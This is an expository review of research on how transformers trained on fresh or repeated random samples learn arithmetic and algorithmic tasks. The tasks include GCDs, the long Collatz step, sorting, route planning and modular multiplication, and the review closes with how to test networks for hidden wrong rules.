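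Uniform sampling produces few easy examples. About 90% of the numbers are above 100,000, and a pair like 6 and 9 almost never appears. Charton therefore tried *log-uniform* sampling, which draws the logarithm of each number uniformly, making one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones. Both numbers are then below 10 in about 3% of pairs and below 100 in 11%.

On the same uniform test pairs as before, the base 10 network's accuracy rose from 84.7% to 97.6%, and the number of GCDs it learned rose from 13 to 48. The best result was 73 GCDs, with base 2401. Training on a different distribution from the test distribution helped a lot here, although it usually hurts.

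Charton suggests that the network memorises the small cases and that this helps it learn the large ones. The memorisation is plausible, because pairs of one-digit numbers repeat too often to be fresh inputs in any useful sense. In 300 million log-uniform pairs, each of the 81 one-digit pairs appears about 100,000 times on average.

Charton also made the frequency of each GCD *k* proportional to 1/*k* instead of 1/*k*². Combined with log-uniform numbers, this raised the count for base 1000 from 71 GCDs to 91. Accuracy on random pairs fell from 99.1% to 97.9%, so which network is better depends on the test used.

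When every GCD was made equally common in the training pairs, accuracy on random pairs in base 10 was 81% at one epoch and 6% at the next. The network still sorted pairs by the same divisors, but the answer it gave for each group kept changing. For all pairs whose GCD was divisible by neither 2 nor 5, it answered 1 at epoch 266, either 11 or 19 at epoch 267, and 73 at epoch 268.

This explains the third rule. Under ordinary sampling, the smallest GCD in each group is the most common, so always giving that answer lowers the loss most. When all the GCDs in a group are equally common, no answer is better than another. The network had learned to sort pairs into groups and to give each group its most frequent answer.

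### The long Collatz step

A GCD network can do well with a short list of answers, but *Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) uses a task where nearly every input needs a different calculation or gives a different result. The task is based on the Collatz sequence, which halves a number if it is even and replaces *n* with (3*n* + 1)/2 if it is odd.

A *long Collatz step* starts from an odd number. It applies (3*n* + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves until the result is odd again. Starting from 11, the first loop gives 17 and then 26, and the second gives 13. If the first loop runs *u* times and the second *h* times, the result is

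((3/2)^*u* × (*n* + 1) − 1) / 2^*h*.

For 11, *u* = 2 and *h* = 1, so this is (9/4 × 12 − 1)/2 = 13.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random odd numbers up to 10¹². Only about 90,000 of these would be repeats, by the formula for repeated draws. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

Bases 16, 24 and 32 reached 99.7%. Every even base except 38 reached at least 88%, while the odd bases ranged from 25% for base 3 to 89% for base 33. The scores also clustered, with eight odd bases ending at 55–56% and eleven at 70–71%. The learning curves jumped between the same few levels whatever the base.

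The levels correspond to the endings of the input in binary. Once a network had learned an ending, it got over 95% of the inputs with that ending right, and it got less than 1% of the others. All the networks learned the endings in the same order:

| Endings learned | Loop lengths (*u*, *h*) | Share of odd numbers | Running total | Bases that stopped here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | (1, 1) | 25% | 25% | 3 |
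| 1011 | (2, 1) | 12.5% | 37.5% | 11 |
| 1101, 00111 | (1, 2), (3, 1) | 18.75% | 56.25% | 5, 13, 19 and others |
| 00101, 10011, 101111 | (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 15.6% | 71.9% | 7, 21, 27 and others |

Every input is odd. Among odd numbers, one in 4 ends in 001 in binary and one in 8 ends in 1011, so the expected accuracy for base 11 is 1/4 + 1/8 = 37.5%. The network scored 37.3%.

The endings matter because they determine how long the two loops run. The number of 1s at the end gives *u*. For example, 11 is 1011 in binary, which ends in two 1s. Charton and Narayanan proved that the last *u* + *h* + 1 binary digits determine both lengths. If the base is a power of 2, a network can get those binary digits from the last digits of its input.

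In an odd base, the loop lengths *u* and *h* depend on the whole number, and it is not known how the networks find them. When Charton and Narayanan trained networks only to convert numbers from odd bases to bases such as 2 or 24, none got more than 0.2% right. Networks with odd bases also failed when their only task was to give *u* and *h*. They always answered 1 and 1, which is right a quarter of the time, although many of the networks trained on the full step had learned to distinguish several pairs of loop lengths. Charton and Narayanan suspect that the networks get stuck on this easy answer because small improvements on it hardly lower the loss.

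### Right formula, wrong loop length

The wrong answers were as regular as the right ones. For 13 (1101 in binary), the correct sequence is 13, 20, 10, 5, with one step in the first loop and two halvings. The base 11 network had not learned any case with two halvings, and it answered inputs like this as if there were only one. For 13, that would give 10, twice the right answer.

In every odd base except 3, between 59% and 80% of the wrong answers were exactly the right answer multiplied by 2, 4, 8 or another power of 2. In base 27, for example, the network had learned to halve up to three times after a single step in the first loop. If an input needed six halvings, the network did only three, and its answer was eight times too large.

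In even bases, the networks made a variant of this error. Correct answers are always odd, and in an even base the last digit shows whether a number is odd, so the networks nearly always gave an odd number. As a result, many wrong answers differed from twice or four times the correct answer by a small odd number. When the first loop was longer than any a network had learned, the network usually answered as if that loop had the longest length it had learned and was followed by a single halving.

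Charton and Narayanan conclude that in over 90% of failures the arithmetic is right and the loop length is wrong. That describes most of the networks well, but not the best ones. In base 24, there were 243 errors in 100,000 answers, and 225 of those were within 3% of the right answer. A wrong loop length would normally change the answer by a factor of 1.5 or 2, so in these 225 cases the lengths were probably right and some digits wrong. One answer had eight of its ten digits right, with the mistakes in the middle.

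Changing the sampler did not help here as it had with GCDs. When Charton and Narayanan made long first loops much more common in training, no network with an odd base got more than 1.3% right. Among even bases, base 24 rose to 100% after rounding, but many others fell. The natural mix, in which each extra step is half as common, seems to give networks with odd bases an easy class to learn first.

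### What the encoder contains before the answers improve

The title of Charton and Narayanan's paper suggests that the networks have learned more than their answers show. The encoder, which processes the input, might learn something useful before the decoder, which writes the answer, can use it. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, looked for this in a simpler task, a single Collatz step that turns *n* into *n*/2 or 3*n* + 1. Unlike the networks above, these trained on fixed sets of numbers, which they could memorise.

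The first version of this work, from April 2026, used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. From step 2,000, long before the network did well on new inputs, a probe could use the encoder's activity to predict the remainder when *n* is divided by 8, with over 99% accuracy. The encoder seemed to have learned the remainder before the decoder could use it.

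The current version shows that the network did not learn the remainder on division by 8. The network received its numbers in base 8, where that remainder is the last digit. Probes recovered it perfectly from an encoder with random weights, and from the raw digits.

A better test is the first digit of the answer, which depends on several input digits. Probes predicted it correctly 61% of the time from the raw digits, 85% from a random encoder, 94% from the trained encoder at step 2,000, and 99.5% from the trained encoder at step 160,000. The network began to do well on new inputs near step 44,000, so the encoder had learned something about this digit before then.

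Gomezjurado Gonzalez tested how useful that was by freezing the encoder at several points in training and briefly training a new decoder on each version. The new decoder reached 30% accuracy with the encoder from step 2,000, 33% with the one from step 10,000, 60% with the one from step 50,000 and 93% with the one from step 200,000. In this single run, most of the encoder's useful learning happened around the time the answers improved or later.

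The follow-up also explains part of the effect of the base. To compute 3*n* + 1 from right to left, a network has to pass carries between digits. In base 6, the carry that a digit passes on never depends on the carry it receives. In base 8, it sometimes does. For example, 3 × 5 = 15 passes on a carry of 1, but an incoming carry of 1 makes the total 16, which passes on 2. Networks needed about 400 different training numbers to reach 90% accuracy in base 6, and about 6,000 in base 8. When Gomezjurado Gonzalez replaced 3*n* + 1 with 5*n* + 1, the advantage moved to bases 10 and 20, as predicted before training. With enough training numbers, every base reached full accuracy on this task, which did not happen with the long Collatz step.

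### Whether these networks learned a rule

Each set of networks trained on fresh numbers failed consistently on whole classes of inputs, so neither set learned an operation that works on every input. They did not rely mainly on stored examples either, since a network that guesses at inputs it has not stored would not fail in the same way across a whole class.

The standard method for finding GCDs is Euclid's algorithm, which divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until there is no remainder. For 45 and 30, the first remainder is 15, and 15 divides 30 exactly, so the GCD is 15. The method needs no list of primes and works in any base. Charton concludes that the networks instead learned a kind of sieve, which starts with the divisors of the base and adds one prime at a time. On this reading, the networks' method is still incomplete,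 but "eventually, all GCD will be learned this way".

That prediction is doubtful in practice. The network has to learn each prime separately, and larger primes divide both numbers less often. The prime 1,009 does so in about one random pair in a million, or roughly one pair every three epochs. Among the networks that still followed the three rules, even those trained on the most favourable mix of pairs had learned only the primes up to 53. Failing on larger primes lowers the score on a random test only slightly, because only about 0.6% of random pairs have a GCD above 100.

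The disagreement over the Collatz networks is harder to settle. Charton and Narayanan argue that these networks do not depend on shallow statistical patterns, because the classes they learn match a theorem about the sequence and, when they make errors, they apply the correct formula with the wrong loop lengths. They suggest that a network has something like the general formula from early on and learns only to recognise when each pair of lengths applies. They also call the result disappointing because no network learned an algorithm that works for all inputs.

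A sceptic can explain the same behaviour more simply. Once *u* and *h* are fixed, the formula is a multiplication and an addition. For numbers ending in 001, it is (3*n* + 1)/4. A network could learn a separate formula for each of several endings and apply one of these to numbers with other endings. In *Mathematical Discovery*, a talk on the study, Charton similarly describes the process as "pattern matching over inputs, then regression to outputs". High accuracy would not require many formulas. A program covering only the 66 pairs of lengths that add up to 12 or less would get 99.7% of random odd numbers right, the same as the best networks.

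The failures on long loops support the sceptic's view. A network that had learned to repeat a step until the result became even should handle at least some loops longer than those it had already mastered, but the network for base 24 got every input with a first loop of 11 or more steps wrong. It could still have learned a shared formula but have a limited ability to recognise loop lengths. Under either explanation, a network would give the same answers on every class it has learned. Distinguishing between them would require evidence about the network's internal computation, or about whether it needs fewer examples to learn each new class than it needed for the classes before it.

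## Why a perfect score on random inputs can hide a wrong rule

The GCD and Collatz networks made enough mistakes on random inputs to show what they had not learned. A network with a perfect score provides no such evidence, but its method may still be wrong. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers to sort 16 numbers, with new random lists at every step. The networks they analysed all reached 100% accuracy, yet some of them could not sort a shuffled run of consecutive numbers, such as 101 to 116.

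### Two ways to sort a list

Each list held 16 different whole numbers from 1 to 256. The network had to write them out from smallest to largest, so at each step it had to find the smallest number in the list that was larger than the one it had just written. One attention layer is enough for this, but Gatmiry and colleagues gave their networks two to see what the extra layer would do. Training took 60,000 steps with 4,096 lists each, or 246 million lists in total. There are about 10²⁵ possible sets of 16 numbers, so memorising lists could not help.

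Gatmiry and colleagues disabled the second attention layer in each trained network. Some networks still sorted every list, and almost all the others sorted none. The researchers call a network *single-stage* if it can sort without that layer and *two-stage* if it can't. Both kinds failed without the first attention layer. The networks had trained on the same lists in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

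Suppose a network has just written 40, and the next larger numbers in the list are 47, 61 and 90. In a single-stage network, attention goes mostly to 47 but partly to 61 and perhaps 90, and later layers have to pick 47 out of the mixture. On average, 3.6 numbers each receive more than 4% of the attention.

A two-stage network searches twice. For gaps of ordinary size, its first attention layer focuses most strongly on the right number about 86% of the time. The second layer appears to treat the first layer's result as an upper limit. For example, if the first search lands on 61, the second covers only the range from 40 to 61 and finds 47. The second layer focuses on the right number about 99.5% of the time. When the next number is very close, the first layer of most two-stage networks finds it without the second layer.

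Gatmiry and colleagues tested the idea of an upper limit by forcing the first layer to attend to a chosen number while the current number was 250. As they chose larger numbers, the second layer's focus moved up, usually staying between 250 and the chosen number, and levelled off near 300. This pattern broke down when the chosen number was very close to 250, so the account covers only part of what these networks do. The evidence for the division into two kinds comes from the ablation alone, so the division doesn't depend on this account.

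### Why consecutive numbers are a problem

If a list contains *K* different numbers from 1 to *N*, neighbours in the sorted list differ by (*N* + 1)/(*K* + 1) on average. For the training lists this is 257/17, or about 15. A single-stage network can usually separate numbers that far apart. In a run of consecutive numbers, several candidates differ by only 1 or 2, and the later layers presumably cannot identify which one in the mixture comes next.

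Random sampling practically never produces such a list. There are *N* − *K* + 1 runs of *K* consecutive numbers, and all sets of *K* numbers are equally likely, so the probability of a run is

(*N* − *K* + 1) / C(*N*, *K*) = 241 / (1.0 × 10²⁵) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻²³,

where C(*N*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* numbers from *N*. The expected number of complete runs in the whole of training is about 6 in a thousand trillion. A random test would not contain one either, and the *e*/*q* bound allows a network to fail on every such list without any visible effect on its score.

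The numbers in longer lists have to lie closer together. The chance that a given gap is exactly 1 is *K*/*N*. The last column of the table gives the expected number of sets of four consecutive numbers in a list, counting overlapping sets separately.

| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Chance that a given gap is 1 | Stretches of four consecutive numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (training) | 15.1 | 6% | 0.003 |
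| 32 | 7.8 | 12.5% | 0.05 |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 0.9 |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 15 |
| 256 | 1 | 100% | 253 |

The training lists contain nearly one pair of consecutive numbers each, on average, but they rarely contain crowded stretches. Eight consecutive numbers should have occurred only about twice in all 246 million lists.

When Gatmiry and colleagues tested the networks on longer lists, up to all 256 numbers, only the two-stage networks sorted them almost perfectly. At eight times the training length, the first attention layer of a single-stage network spread its attention over 8.7 numbers on average, compared with 3.1 in a two-stage network.

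They also trained networks on lists of other lengths. With training lists of 32 numbers, single-stage networks got 89% of the steps right on a shuffled run of 32 consecutive numbers. A complete answer needs 31 correct steps, so few complete lists would come out right. With training lists of 64, where small gaps are common, even single-stage networks handled consecutive runs perfectly. This supports the view that single-stage networks failed because training rarely produced crowded lists.

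The two-stage networks have not learned a rule in the strict sense either. Gatmiry and colleagues built lists with one large gap, such as a jump from 20 to 200. Every network handled gaps up to some size and failed abruptly beyond it, though two-stage networks usually handled larger gaps than single-stage ones trained on lists of the same length. Testing on longer lists cannot reveal this fault, because large gaps become rarer as lists grow.

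### Starting weights and the opposite case

Small changes to the starting weights determined which method a network learned. In one experiment with numbers up to 128, Gatmiry and colleagues drew the starting weights of both layers with a typical size of 0.01, and 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. Raising the typical size to 0.013 in the second layer made all 100 two-stage. Raising it to 0.012 in the first layer instead made none two-stage. A likely reason is that larger starting weights in a layer produce larger gradients, so that layer learns sooner. If the first layer solves the task by itself, little loss remains to train the second.

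Harder tasks also produced more two-stage networks. Nearly all networks were single-stage with numbers up to 64, while most were two-stage with numbers up to 512. Wider networks were less likely to become two-stage. With numbers up to 256, every network that represented each token with 32 values became two-stage, and none that used 80 did.

Whether the single-stage method generalises better than the two-stage one depends on the task. In sorting it generalised less well, even though it uses less of the network and so might seem simpler. Gatmiry and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers to find the smallest of 16 numbers up to 4,096, with repeats allowed. They again found single-stage and two-stage networks, but this time the single-stage ones did better on longer lists. The two-stage networks failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow,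 but they did better on lists with duplicates.

Duplicates are difficult because attention gives each item a share proportional to the exponential of its score. If the minimum has score *a*₁ and there are *n* copies of the next smallest number, each with score *a*₂, the minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if

*a*₁ − *a*₂ > ln *n*.

The second layer may help to create this margin. Whether it also helps on long lists depends on which inputs become common there, and we can't tell that from the number of layers a network uses. On a third task, making change by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to generalise better, but the link was weaker than for sorting.

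The sorting result doesn't apply to all single-stage networks. The networks above had one attention *head* per layer, meaning one pattern of attention. Single-stage networks with two heads per layer also sorted long lists. The weakness therefore seems to come from relying on one blurred pattern, and adding either a second head or a second layer can fix it.

### Length as a test

The same kind of fault appeared in 2016, when Price and colleagues trained Neural GPUs to do arithmetic. Besides the adders that failed on long carries, they trained networks to multiply decimal numbers. One was almost perfect on random numbers of up to 100 digits and got 2 × 2 right, but it could fail on 2 × 2 when both 2s had long rows of zeros in front of them. Random digits almost never produce long rows of zeros, just as random lists almost never produce long runs of consecutive numbers.

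Price and colleagues' networks passed a length test and still failed, but networks more often fail the length test itself. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. They drew fresh training sequences of 1 to 40 tokens and tested the networks on sequences of 41 to 500. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks problems by the memory a machine needs to solve them. Some need a fixed amount, others need a stack, where the machine can reach only the top item, and others need a tape that it can read and write anywhere.

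The table gives the share of output tokens that the best of ten networks got right on the longer sequences. Guessing would score 50%, or 20% for sorting. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. An LSTM is a recurrent network that is better at counting.

| Task | Recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | Recurrent with stack | Recurrent with tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
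| Parity of a row of bits | 100% | 100% | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing a sequence | 62% | 61% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing a sequence twice | 50% | 58% | 53% | 53% | 100% |
| Binary addition | 50% | 56% | 54% | 53% | 100% |
| Sorting a few kinds of symbol | 28% | 99% | 92% | 78% | 71% |

More data and longer training did not fix the failures, even when the network had fitted its training sequences perfectly. This is strong evidence that fresh sampling alone does not produce an algorithm that works on sequences of every length.

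However, a transformer that fails on long inputs has not necessarily learned a wrong method. Transformers usually receive a code for each token's position, and a sound procedure might break when those codes are unfamiliar. Codes for positions beyond 40 never occurred in training, and Delétang and colleagues found that on one task the first layer's activity looked similar for sequences of 40 and 50 tokens but completely different for 150. Gatmiry and colleagues left position codes out of their networks, so unfamiliar codes cannot explain why their single-stage networks failed.

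Later results are much better, though most depend on special help. *Position as Probability* (2025) lists several earlier successes on addition. Networks trained on 20-digit sums got 97.9% of 100-digit sums right when they received a code for each digit's place in its number. Networks trained on 40-digit sums reached 99% at 100 digits with labels on the digits and one particular kind of position code, but scored zero with the same labels and other position codes.

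*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained an ordinary transformer with ordinary position codes on 2 million sums of 1 to 16 digits, written units first so that carries run in the direction of writing. The network then answered 17-digit sums and trained on 50,000 of its own answers, then did the same with 18 digits, and so on. It became nearly perfect up to 100 digits. This is a real gain, because nobody supplied correct answers for the longer sums. But the network had to extend its method by only one digit at a time, which is less demanding than going straight from 16 digits to 100.

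High scores on long random sums don't resolve Price and colleagues' objection either, because only about 4 in a million random 100-digit sums contain a carry that runs through seven or more columns.

According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), how well transformers generalise to longer inputs varies from problem to problem for reasons that remain unclear, and often depends on neither the size of the network nor the number of training examples. A prominent conjecture is that they generalise to longer inputs if the task has a short program in RASP-L, a small programming language designed to match what a transformer can compute. Sorting has such a program, so the conjecture correctly predicts that transformers can generalise on it, but it does not predict which of Gatmiry and colleagues' networks will do so.

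*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) treats both the number and the length of training examples as resources. Its bounds predict that, for the same number of training tokens, a few long sequences can teach a network more than many short ones, because informative events can be much more common in long sequences. The crowded stretches in sorting fit this prediction well. However, longer training lists also lowered the largest gap that the sorting networks could handle.

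Letting a transformer write out its working does not by itself remove the problem. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) finds that transformers still have a limited ability to generalise to longer problems if the working uses a fixed set of symbols. With an unlimited supply of symbols, a transformer can in theory learn to carry out any computation.

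### Random walks and random games

Long inputs and crowded lists are rare because of how the sampler works, so changing the sampler can change what a network learns. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, compared samplers on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained some transformers on shortest routes and others on random walks, each written as a list of directions from a starting point to a destination, such as "north, east, east". After training, both kinds of network proposed legal turns nearly every time.

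Vafa and colleagues use a simplified version of Connect 4 to show that legal moves are weak evidence that a network keeps track of the state of a game. Players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is legal unless the column is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time.

They therefore used two stricter measures. If two different routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. The *compression* score is the share of such pairs for which it does. If two routes lead to different places or have different destinations, some continuations are valid after one but not the other. The *distinction* score, in the version given below, is the share of these continuations that the network allows only after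 the route where they are valid.

The researchers also forced detours by replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, with some fixed probability at each step, and letting the network continue from there. They ran similar tests on two networks for Othello, a board game on an 8 × 8 grid. One had trained on championship games. The blog post *actually othello gpt has a linear emergent world* describes the other's training games, in which a program picked each move uniformly at random from the legal ones.

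| Training data | Compression | Distinction | Valid with no detours | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Championship games | 0% | 27% | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Random games | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The networks look equally good without detours, but when one step in ten is a detour, those trained on purposeful routes and expert games almost always fail. Vafa explains in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* that random Othello play would in theory show every possible move, including "the bad moves championship players wouldn't make". A detour puts the network in a situation that a sensible driver or player would have avoided, so training on sensible behaviour does not prepare it.

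The comparison is not entirely fair. The random-walk network had 1.5 billion weights and trained on 91 million sequences, while the shortest-route network had 89 million weights and trained on 2.9 million. The Othello training sets also differed in size, with about 140,000 championship games against millions of random ones. But Vafa and colleagues trained another network with 1.5 billion weights on 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths. It handled detours no better than the small shortest-route network. More data and more weights are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for the Manhattan result, but there is no such comparison for Othello.

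Even the random-walk network scored only 50% on compression. This measure is strict, since a pair of routes fails if the network gives any step in 30 sampled continuations a probability below 1% after one route but not after the other. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the network's directions, and needed streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Occasional random mistakes alone don't explain this, because the map was much closer to the real one when they drew it from correct directions with random mistakes added at the same rate.

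Random walks help here because random turns lead to many different situations. Random lists and random sums help less, because drawing every number independently makes crowded lists and long carries extremely rare. We therefore need to know how often a sampler produces each kind of situation, not just that it is random. Charton's log-uniform sampling likewise improved the GCD networks by making small operands common.

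### Sampling by shape

One way to control this is to choose the kind of situation first and then build an example around it. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* for a transformer that executes programs in MicroPy, a small language they designed. The transformer performs one step at a time, such as looking up a variable or choosing a branch. A separate procedure deletes completed working, so the transformer never processes more than 4,096 tokens at once.

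Xu and colleagues used two samplers. One generated random programs and turned their steps into training examples. The other first specified the unfinished operations around a single step and the values in memory, then built a program that reached exactly that situation. The second sampler could produce rare combinations as often as the researchers wanted.

The trained network executed 252 programs written by people, including binary multiplication and a search for solutions to logical formulas, without getting any token wrong. The longest run took 7,552 lines, about 60 times the limit of 128 in training. This is impressive, but the network had to perform many more steps of a familiar size, rather than read an input 60 times longer than usual.

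An *ablated* sampler, which made some kinds of step rare, gave a different result. Xu and colleagues describe two failures. In one, the network had to copy 52 recorded memory changes into a single list, longer than any it had written in training. It got the first 107 tokens right, then wrote the name of the wrong object, and copied the remaining 200 or so correctly. The output was well formed and looked plausible. The correct name was in the input but not among the network's ten most likely choices.

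In the other, training had included no functions without arguments. On a program that used one, the network made seven mistakes in 3,544 steps, all near calls to such functions, and the program failed. The network got about 99.8% of the steps right, so the share of correct steps is a poor guide to whether the program works.

The network trained with the full sampler made neither mistake. These two cases were chosen, so they don't give a failure rate, and the successful results come from one training run. Those results also depended on the researchers anticipating both kinds of step and deliberately including them. A kind of step that nobody anticipated would be missing from both the training data and the tests.

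### When a sampler contains only hard cases

In the examples so far, training succeeded but left a hidden fault. In reinforcement learning, a poor choice of examples can prevent learning altogether. The network is rewarded for a correct final answer but has no correct working to copy. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the input describes two separate chains of *n* points, with arrows leading along each chain. The network starts at one point and has to name the end of that chain. It can write down points one by one until it reaches either end.

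A simple one-layer transformer provably learns to follow the arrows if a constant share of its training examples start within a fixed distance of the end. The proof also requires the other examples to be sufficiently hard, but experiments suggest this is unnecessary. The training time grows roughly as *n*², and the trained network also works from starting points much further away. If all the examples start at least some fixed fraction of the chain from the end, the network's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a training time that grows exponentially with *n*.

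An untrained network often jumps to the wrong place, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. The reward then doesn't depend on whether its earlier steps were good. If the network avoided such a jump with probability 0.8 at each step (an invented figure), it would complete three steps without one about half the time, but 50 steps only about once in 70,000 attempts. Easy examples give it useful rewards from the start, and it learns from them the same step that long chains require.

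Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights, to solve systems of arithmetic equations. All the test problems had complexity 15 on the researchers' scale. Training only on problems of that complexity gave 52.9% accuracy, and training only on very simple problems did not work. An even mixture of complexities from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. A mixture from 1 to 10 still gave 91.6%, even though it contained no problem as hard as those in the test.

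The proof covers only a very simple kind of transformer that already slightly prefers moving forwards along the chain. Its practical conclusion is that matching the training distribution to the test distribution can be much worse than including easier problems, and the experiments suggest that this holds more widely.

### Tests for a wrong rule

These failures suggest four additions to an ordinary test on random inputs.

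Testers can construct structured inputs from the steps a correct procedure must perform. For addition, these include long carries and rows of zeros. For sorting, they include consecutive runs, large gaps and, where the task allows them, duplicates. For a network that plans routes or plays a game, they include forced detours. Nobody can list every awkward case in advance, so it also helps to search for inputs on which two trained copies disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong.

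Longer inputs can expose faults that testers didn't anticipate, because some rare patterns become common in them. Other rare patterns, such as large gaps between values in a sorting task, become even rarer, so testers also need difficult inputs of the same length as the training inputs. If a transformer fails only on longer inputs, testers should check whether unfamiliar position codes caused the failure before concluding that it learned a shortcut.

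Accuracy should be reported separately for each class of input (*stratified*), such as each carry length or each smallest gap. Every class needs equally thorough testing, however rarely the sampler produces it. A thousand test questions from one class give an equally reliable error rate whether that class makes up half of all random inputs or one in a trillion. Only completely correct answers should count, since a network can get nearly every token right and still fail at the task.

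Finally, researchers need to train with several random seeds to find out what a method can produce. In Gatmiry and colleagues' experiment with equal starting weights, 26% of seeds gave a two-stage sorter. At that rate, researchers need ten runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In Price and colleagues' experiment, 5.5% of copies handled carries of 33 columns or more, so the same chance of seeing such an adder requires 53 runs. Running more seeds doesn't show whether a particular copy is sound, so any copy someone intends to use has to pass the other tests itself.

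## When repeated examples teach a rule that fresh ones do not

On several tasks, networks do much worse with fresh inputs than with repeated ones, so memorisation is not the only obstacle to learning a rule. Charton and Kempe trained transformers for the same number of steps and varied only the number of different examples. On one task, many networks learned the rule when each example appeared about a dozen times, but none did when examples almost never repeated.

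### Multiplication modulo 67

The network receives two whole numbers up to a million and must output the remainder when their product is divided by 67. Charton and Kempe call the number of distinct examples the *data budget*, and the total number processed, including repeats, the *training budget*. The table covers runs with a training budget of 600 million.

| Distinct examples | Average showings of each | Average accuracy | Networks that reached 50% | Networks that reached 99% |
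|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 600 | 1.6% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 million | 120 | 3.8% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 13 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited (fresh) | 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

A product is divisible by 67 if either number is, so a remainder of 0 is about twice as common as any other. A program that always answers 0 scores 3.0%, and the networks trained on fresh data always answered 0.

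The successful networks improved in sudden steps, with a long plateau at 51% before the last step. A network that could compute the answer only up to its sign modulo 67, and guessed between, say, 30 and 37, would score 51.5%. That would fit the plateau, but Charton and Kempe did not test whether the networks were doing this.

Longer training did not help the networks given fresh data, and all 19 that trained on 2 billion examples failed to learn the task. Of 19 networks given 100 million distinct examples, one had learned the task after 1 billion training examples and five had after 2 billion. After 2 billion, each distinct example had appeared about 20 times, as often as in the successful runs with smaller sets.

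### Divisors and eigenvalues

Charton had already studied greatest common divisors (GCDs) with fresh pairs, where networks succeeded only partly, and repeating pairs improved the results. After about a billion training examples, networks trained on 25 million distinct pairs got an average of 62 of the first 100 GCDs right, and those trained on 50 million got 60. The average was 37 with 100 million pairs and 27 with fresh pairs.

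The third task was to find the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks space along certain directions. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5%. In Charton's earlier work, transformers needed eight layers to learn this task for 10 × 10 matrices, and four-layer ones failed. With repeated examples, 4 of 30 four-layer networks reached 99% accuracy. All five networks trained on fresh matrices failed, but this comparison is weak because five runs would all fail about half the time even if fresh data had the same 4-in-30 success rate. The multiplication result is based on far more runs.

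### When the examples are too few

The best number of distinct examples depends on how long training lasts. After 30 million training examples, the GCD networks trained on only 1 or 5 million distinct pairs got 20 GCDs right, while all the others got 13. The networks with 1 million pairs then stalled at 21, and those with 5 million at about 38. From 450 million training examples on, the networks with 25 million pairs did best.

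Networks trained on the smaller sets stalled because they overfitted, which Charton and Kempe define as the test loss rising while the training loss still falls. They show how overfitting can prevent learning altogether, using ten networks trained on 200,000 matrices of size 5 × 5. For the first 2 million training examples, or ten showings of each matrix, all ten networks behaved alike and got few answers right. Six then began to overfit and stayed at about 2% accuracy. In the other four, the test loss dropped suddenly before overfitting began, and accuracy rose above 95%. These four overfitted too, but much later and with little damage.

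When examples repeat, a network may therefore either learn the rule first or memorise the examples first, and chance can decide which. A network that memorises first may still learn the rule much later, which is called grokking. The six networks that memorised first here had not learned the rule when training stopped.

### Repeating only a small part of the data

Charton and Kempe tried to get the benefit of repetition without the overfitting. In *two-set training*, they pick *S* examples at random and draw each training example from this small set with probability *p*, and from the rest of the data otherwise. Over *T* training examples, each member of the small set comes up on average

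*pT*/*S* times.

For GCDs, one of the best settings was *S* = 50,000 and *p* = 0.25. With *T* = 600 million, each of the repeated pairs appeared about 3,000 times in training. The benefit of repetition remained when the other three quarters of the training examples were all fresh. The network then got 67 GCDs right on average, compared with 25 for networks that trained only on fresh pairs.

Two-set training also worked on multiplication modulo 67, but the results depended heavily on the settings. When 2.5 million repeated examples made up a quarter of the training data and fresh examples made up the rest, 15 of 26 networks reached 99% accuracy. None of 26 networks reached even 50% when 1 million repeated examples made up a tenth of the data, although each repeated example was shown 60 times in both cases.

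The repeated examples did not need to be special. Charton and Kempe tried filling the small set with easy pairs or with pairs that have rare GCDs, and most of these choices did no better than a random one. Replacing the small set after each example had come up 25 to 100 times also made little difference. But repeated and fresh examples had to be mixed within each batch. When each batch came from only one of the two sets, the networks never got more than 15 GCDs right and none learned multiplication.

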